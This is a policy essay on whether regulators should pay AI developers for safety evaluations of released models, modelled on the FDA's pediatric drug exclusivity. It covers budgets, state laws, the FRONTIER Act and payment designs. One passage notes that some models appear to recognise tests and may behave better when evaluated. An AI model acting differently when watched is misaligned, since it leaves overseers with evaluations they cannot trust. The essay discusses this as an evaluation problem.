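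One obvious use of the precedent is testing AI models for young users. Tech Policy Press' *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* describes a new institute that will set safety standards for AI products that young people use, test the products and publish the results. Its backers include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest and the Walton Family Foundation. The article cites the FDA's testing of pediatric drugs as a precedent, although companies and universities run most of those trials and the FDA reviews them. The institute is probably the closest existing thing to a pediatric program for AI, but its funding goes to the tester instead of the developer.

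### Who tests released models, and at what cost

Developers already plan some tests after release. In an early comparison of three companies' policies, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the companies typically scheduled evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. A company could therefore receive payment for tests it had already promised to run. The plan to reward rare-disease research that companies did without a reward has the same weakness.

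Tests run after a model's launch can find problems that earlier tests missed. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, OpenAI reportedly rushed its evaluations of GPT-4o in 2024, and an internal analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded the company's limits for harmful persuasion. If OpenAI had been required to finish testing before launch, it might have found this sooner.

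Outsiders have more trouble testing an AI model than testing a drug. The NIH could pay a university to study an old antibiotic because any hospital can buy it. Anyone can test an AI model whose weights, the numbers that make it up, are free to download. But most of the best-known models run only on the developer's computers, under the developer's terms. The Federation of American Scientists says that companies forbid researchers to check whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can be manipulated in ways that threaten national security. The companies also do not release their own evaluations in reproducible form. A law protecting good-faith researchers would therefore let more people test these models at very little public cost, and Congress could try that before paying anyone.

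The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and developers choose whether to submit a model before release. In *Check Before Launch*, Third Way, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and considers it too small for reliable, systematic testing. The White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

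Private auditors are scarce as well. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a later plan for federal regulation, argues that there is no healthy market in independent verification yet and that government examiners must do the work at first. Later in September, six companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed with the White House on commitments that included independent audits. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce the commitments.

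No good public figure exists for the cost of a full safety evaluation. An automated set of questions may need little more than computing time, while a study with expert attackers or hundreds of volunteers can require months of skilled work. If a thorough evaluation cost $4 million, CAISI's $15 million budget would cover at most three, leaving $3 million for the rest of the center's work. The cost of pediatric trials was similarly uncertain in the first years of pediatric exclusivity.

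### What the law requires of models already on sale

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Regulators could enforce the rules against newer models from August 2026, according to LexBlog. Developers will have withdrawn many of the older models before the 2027 deadline, so those models may never have to comply.

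American states regulate the developer more than the individual model. California's SB 53 is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in its final form in March 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Davis Polk explains that New York will require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report safety incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that both states define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million.

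Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. It is the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

These frameworks can cover a model for as long as people use it, but each developer writes its own and so largely decides which tests it must run. The fines are also low. New York and Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and California can fine it up to $1 million per violation. A developer that skipped a $4 million evaluation promised in its framework would save money even after paying the maximum fine for a first violation, though damage to its reputation might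 deter it more than the fine.

Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on July 23, 2026. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers would publish a risk report for each new or substantially modified model, but not for an unchanged model already on sale. The largest developers would also have to retain a licensed verifier to keep assessing their risks, and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. At the maximum fine, delaying the $4 million evaluation by five days would cost a developer more than running it. The bill would replace the parts of the state laws that overlap with it.

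Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were negotiating a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither provision had become law by the end of September, when Duball described Congress as deadlocked and President Trump as opposed to legislation.

### Where the comparison is weakest

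Pediatric exclusivity rewards drug companies by delaying cheap generic copies. No law protects a new AI model from competition for a fixed period, so rivals can sell comparable models from the first day and the government has no protection to extend. Congress could in theory bar rivals from part of the market for six months, but that would keep out better and safer products as well as imitations. The reward would instead have to be money or some other advantage, which someone would have to provide.

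The FDA's timetable would not work either. Ten months can pass before a company accepts a written request, and an AI developer may have replaced the model by then. A finding about a retired model helps few people, whereas one about a blood pressure drug stays useful for as long as doctors prescribe it. Some old models do remain in use, because some businesses build products on a particular version and keep it for years, and because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A developer can also rerun a well-made test on the next model, probably for much less than the first run cost.

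A developer can change a model's instructions, safety filters or access to other software while still selling it under the same name, whereas a drug's active moiety stays the same. The FRONTIER Act would have a new Commerce Department official define a "substantial" modification within 180 days, which suggests that the definition is still unsettled.

Tests of AI models are less mature than drug trials. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy group, reviewed OpenAI's proposed regulatory framework and found that the measurement methods, thresholds for action and assessment institutions were much less developed than the rest of the plan, which depended on them. Arbel cites studies in which scores on safety tests rose with a model's general capabilities, so general progress could be mistaken for progress in safety. Even with decades of experience in clinical trials, the FDA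 requested some blood pressure studies with badly chosen doses. A regulator that paid for AI tests on a large scale now would probably buy many that later looked useless, which is a reason to start with a few.

A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Developers have found signs that some models recognize tests, perhaps because the task is too neat or the setting is artificial. If a model behaves better when tested, a good result may be weak evidence of how it behaves with customers, though a bad result is still informative.

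Once a model is released, testers can build tasks from real sessions, with users' permission and private details removed, and compare how the model behaves in the test with how it behaves at work. Before release, they have to invent much of this material. This advantage does not solve the problem, but it is one of the better technical arguments for testing after release as well as before.

### Forms of payment

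Suppose a regulator wants the same $4 million evaluation from two developers. One has annual revenue of $20 billion and the other has $50 million. If the reward imitates pediatric exclusivity and pays 1 percent of six months' revenue, the two companies receive:

$20 billion × 0.5 × 0.01 = $100 million

$50 million × 0.5 × 0.01 = $0.25 million

The large company makes a profit of $96 million, and the small one loses $3.75 million if it accepts. A company would need annual revenue of $800 million to break even. A flat payment of $6 million to each company would cover its $4 million cost and leave it $2 million, and would reduce the total bill from $100.25 million to $12 million.

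The table compares this with other forms of payment. The calculation for the customer credit is based on a rate of 10 percent, which Arbel gives as an illustration, and on the assumption that every customer qualifies.

| Form of payment | Who bears the cost | Does it grow with sales? | $20 billion company | $50 million company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of six months' revenue | Taxpayers | Yes | $100 million | $0.25 million |
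| Flat payment | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | No | $6 million | $6 million |
| 25 percent tax credit | Taxpayers | No, it grows with spending on safety | $1 million | $1 million |
| 10 percent tax credit for customers | Taxpayers | Yes | Up to $2 billion a year | Up to $5 million a year |
| Preference in government purchasing | Taxpayers and rival sellers | Usually | Depends on government sales | Depends on government sales |
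| Protection from lawsuits | People the model harms | Usually | Depends on the harm | Depends on the harm |
| Prize or medal | The sponsor | No | Only if it wins | Only if it wins |

The reward for pediatric exclusivity grew with a drug's sales because it consisted of extra time to sell the drug without generic competition. Its main political attraction was that Congress did not have to find the money. A cash reward for testing AI models would not have this advantage, so there is little reason to tie it to sales, which is what made the drug program so expensive.

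The credit for customers has the same fault as exclusivity, since it would pay most for the products that already sell best. Developers would benefit only indirectly, through higher sales or prices. The credit could also influence foreign developers, as Arbel argues, because they would want their products to qualify. But it requires a trusted safety certificate, and nobody can issue one until the standards are better.

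Protecting developers from lawsuits appears to cost the government nothing because the people a model later harms bear the losses. Such protection is also hard to combine with rewarding unfavorable results, since a developer could gain it by documenting a danger without fixing it. Americans for Responsible Innovation rules out any such protection for developers in its federal plan. The EU offers much milder benefits to companies that sign and follow its voluntary code of practice, giving them a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty (EU Reporter, 2025).

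Awarding prestige costs little. Arbel cites the Baldrige Award for quality management, which carries no cash and had estimated benefits about 820 times its costs, though a federal agency commissioned that estimate, so it deserves some caution. Arbel's other example is a workplace safety program whose members have about half the usual injury rate, but safer companies were presumably more likely to join. A medal for perhaps three organizations a year could encourage good research but might not get a specific test done on a specific model.

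The weakness of a flat payment is that it gives the large company little financial reason to run the test. The payment covers the company's costs, but the $2 million left over is less than an hour of its revenue. If a bad result reduced its sales by only 0.1 percent for a year, it would lose $20 million. The company would have to want the test for other reasons, or the law would have to require it. For the small company, $6 million is more than a tenth of a year's revenue, so the offer could easily persuade it to run the test.

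### What an AI written request would contain

CAISI is the obvious body to write the requests because it already evaluates models, but it would need more staff and money. Developers, outside researchers, business customers and groups representing users should be able to propose tests. In the pediatric program, only companies and the FDA had an organized way to propose studies.

The request would have to identify the exact version of the model, the safety filters and tools that customers use with it, and the danger to be tested for. It would also set the number of runs, the analysis, the deadline and how hard the testers must try to make the model misbehave. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the FDA's oversight includes approving developers' testing protocols. Agreeing on the terms in advance matters even more if money depends on the tests.

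If the concern is how a chatbot responds to distressed teenagers in long conversations, the request might call for 2,000 simulated conversations of at least 100 messages each. Half would use an older version of the model for comparison. Clinicians would grade a random sample without knowing which version had produced each conversation. A developer that ran 2,000 short conversations would not earn the payment.

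The deadlines would need to be in weeks. A developer might have two weeks to accept and three months to finish, and if it retired the model before then, the request could move to the successor. The regulator would also have to exclude tests already required by law or by the developer's own safety framework, much as the FDA's 2023 draft guidance would do for pediatric studies.

The developer would earn the payment by meeting the request point by point, as drug companies do. An independent tester would run the evaluation or repeat part of it, and the government would receive the full records. The testers would have to report how often the model seemed to recognize that it was being tested. The developer should still be paid if that rate is high, because otherwise nobody would report it honestly.

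The choice of tester affects how much anyone can trust the result. The FRONTIER Act would have each of the largest developers hire its own verifier, and would ask the Government Accountability Office for yearly reports on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. A verifier that depends on a client for its next contract has a reason to please that client. In the plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, fees go through a fund that the regulator runs, no verifier may earn too much of its income from one developer, and verifiers rotate. Once there are enough verifiers, the government chooses one of the two that examine each type of risk. Those rules would suit a payment scheme better than the FRONTIER Act's arrangement.

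Payment would follow a published scale based on the type and size of the test. The developer would receive it whatever the result, for the same reason that the FDA rewards trials even when the drug fails.

A bad result can be more serious for an AI model than for a drug, however. A medicine that does not work in children gets a new label and stays on the market for adults. A model that can help someone build a weapon endangers people who never used it, and a warning on the product would not protect them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it within 72 hours, and the government could then restrict the model. Payment for the evaluation should not prevent either step. But a developer that expects such a finding will probably decline the request, so a voluntary reward is a poor way to test for the worst dangers.

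The developer should get the money only after the results are public. The FDA lost bargaining power over drug labels because it could grant the reward before label changes were settled. Some details of an AI evaluation, such as a working attack method, would have to stay secret. The regulator should decide what to remove, because a developer may cite security to hide an embarrassing result. Even a heavily redacted report can state what the testers looked for and whether the model failed.

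### Should developers be paid at all?

The simplest objection is that a company should bear the cost of its own risks. AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* draws this lesson from drug regulation, which requires manufacturers to show that a product is safe before selling it. The $4 million evaluation would cost the large company 0.02 percent of its revenue, and it is hard to see why taxpayers should pay instead. AI regulation has begun to follow the same principle. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that large developers will pay fees to cover the cost of administering the Illinois law.

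There are economic arguments for and against subsidizing AI safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI developer that sells access to other businesses. Those businesses lose money when the AI fails, so they will pay more for a safer product. This gives the developer some reason to invest in safety even without regulation. Audits and fines increase that investment at no public cost, but they reduce profits and might slow AI adoption. Subsidies increase both investment and profits, but at public expense. The paper assumes that the businesses are alike, and their losses may not include harm to outsiders, such as victims of a cyberattack.

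Payment after release might also encourage developers to release models before evaluating them. A company that runs the $4 million evaluation before launch pays for it. If it waits and the government later requests the same evaluation, it receives $6 million, a net gain of $2 million. The payment would hardly affect the large company, which earns about $385 million a week and already has a much stronger reason to launch early, but it equals about six weeks' revenue for the small company.

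The regulator could reduce the temptation by refusing to pay for any test that a competent developer would have run before release. It would then pay only for tests whose need became apparent later, such as those prompted by an unexpected use or a new kind of attack. But without settled standards, companies will argue about what a competent developer would have done. Another option is to pay only for models released before Congress announced the scheme. That would work only until developers began to expect another round of payments.

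Money may also be the wrong remedy for the largest companies. Duball describes a New York Times report on OpenAI emails written months before a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, over which OpenAI now faces a lawsuit. In them, executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. A few million dollars for another evaluation would probably not have changed that, since the company seems to have been short of time.

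The case for paying is stronger where no duty applies. The company with $50 million in annual revenue is far below the $500 million threshold in California and New York. The evaluation would cost it 8 percent of that revenue, so it may skip the test or stop offering the model. If the model could cause a catastrophe, a company that cannot afford to test it should not be selling it. For more ordinary risks, such as bad advice to young users, losing a small competitor may do more harm than a $6 million payment. Other developers can also benefit from the results without paying for them, so even a responsible company has too little reason to produce them.

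Arbel's main argument for rewards is political. In April 2026, Arbel saw little support in Washington for mandates and thought rewards could lead to good tests that later laws could adopt. Since then, Illinois has passed its audit law and members of both parties have introduced a bill with heavy fines, so mandates look more achievable. Federal mandates are still uncertain, and tests done for a reward could help settle the standards any mandate will need.

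The law can combine the two approaches by requiring some tests and paying for others. Large developers, and any developer whose model might have catastrophic abilities, would test at their own expense. Smaller developers could earn flat payments for tests beyond their legal duties, funded by a levy on the large ones. The law should not require the regulator to offer payment before ordering a test. That requirement hindered the FDA with drugs already on sale until Congress removed it in 2012.

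Some models would still be left over, including downloadable ones whose developers have closed, lost interest or never had a US office. An order would not reach many of those developers, and the government does not need to pay them, because anyone with a copy of the model can test it. CAISI could hire a university to do the work, as the NIH does for old drugs.
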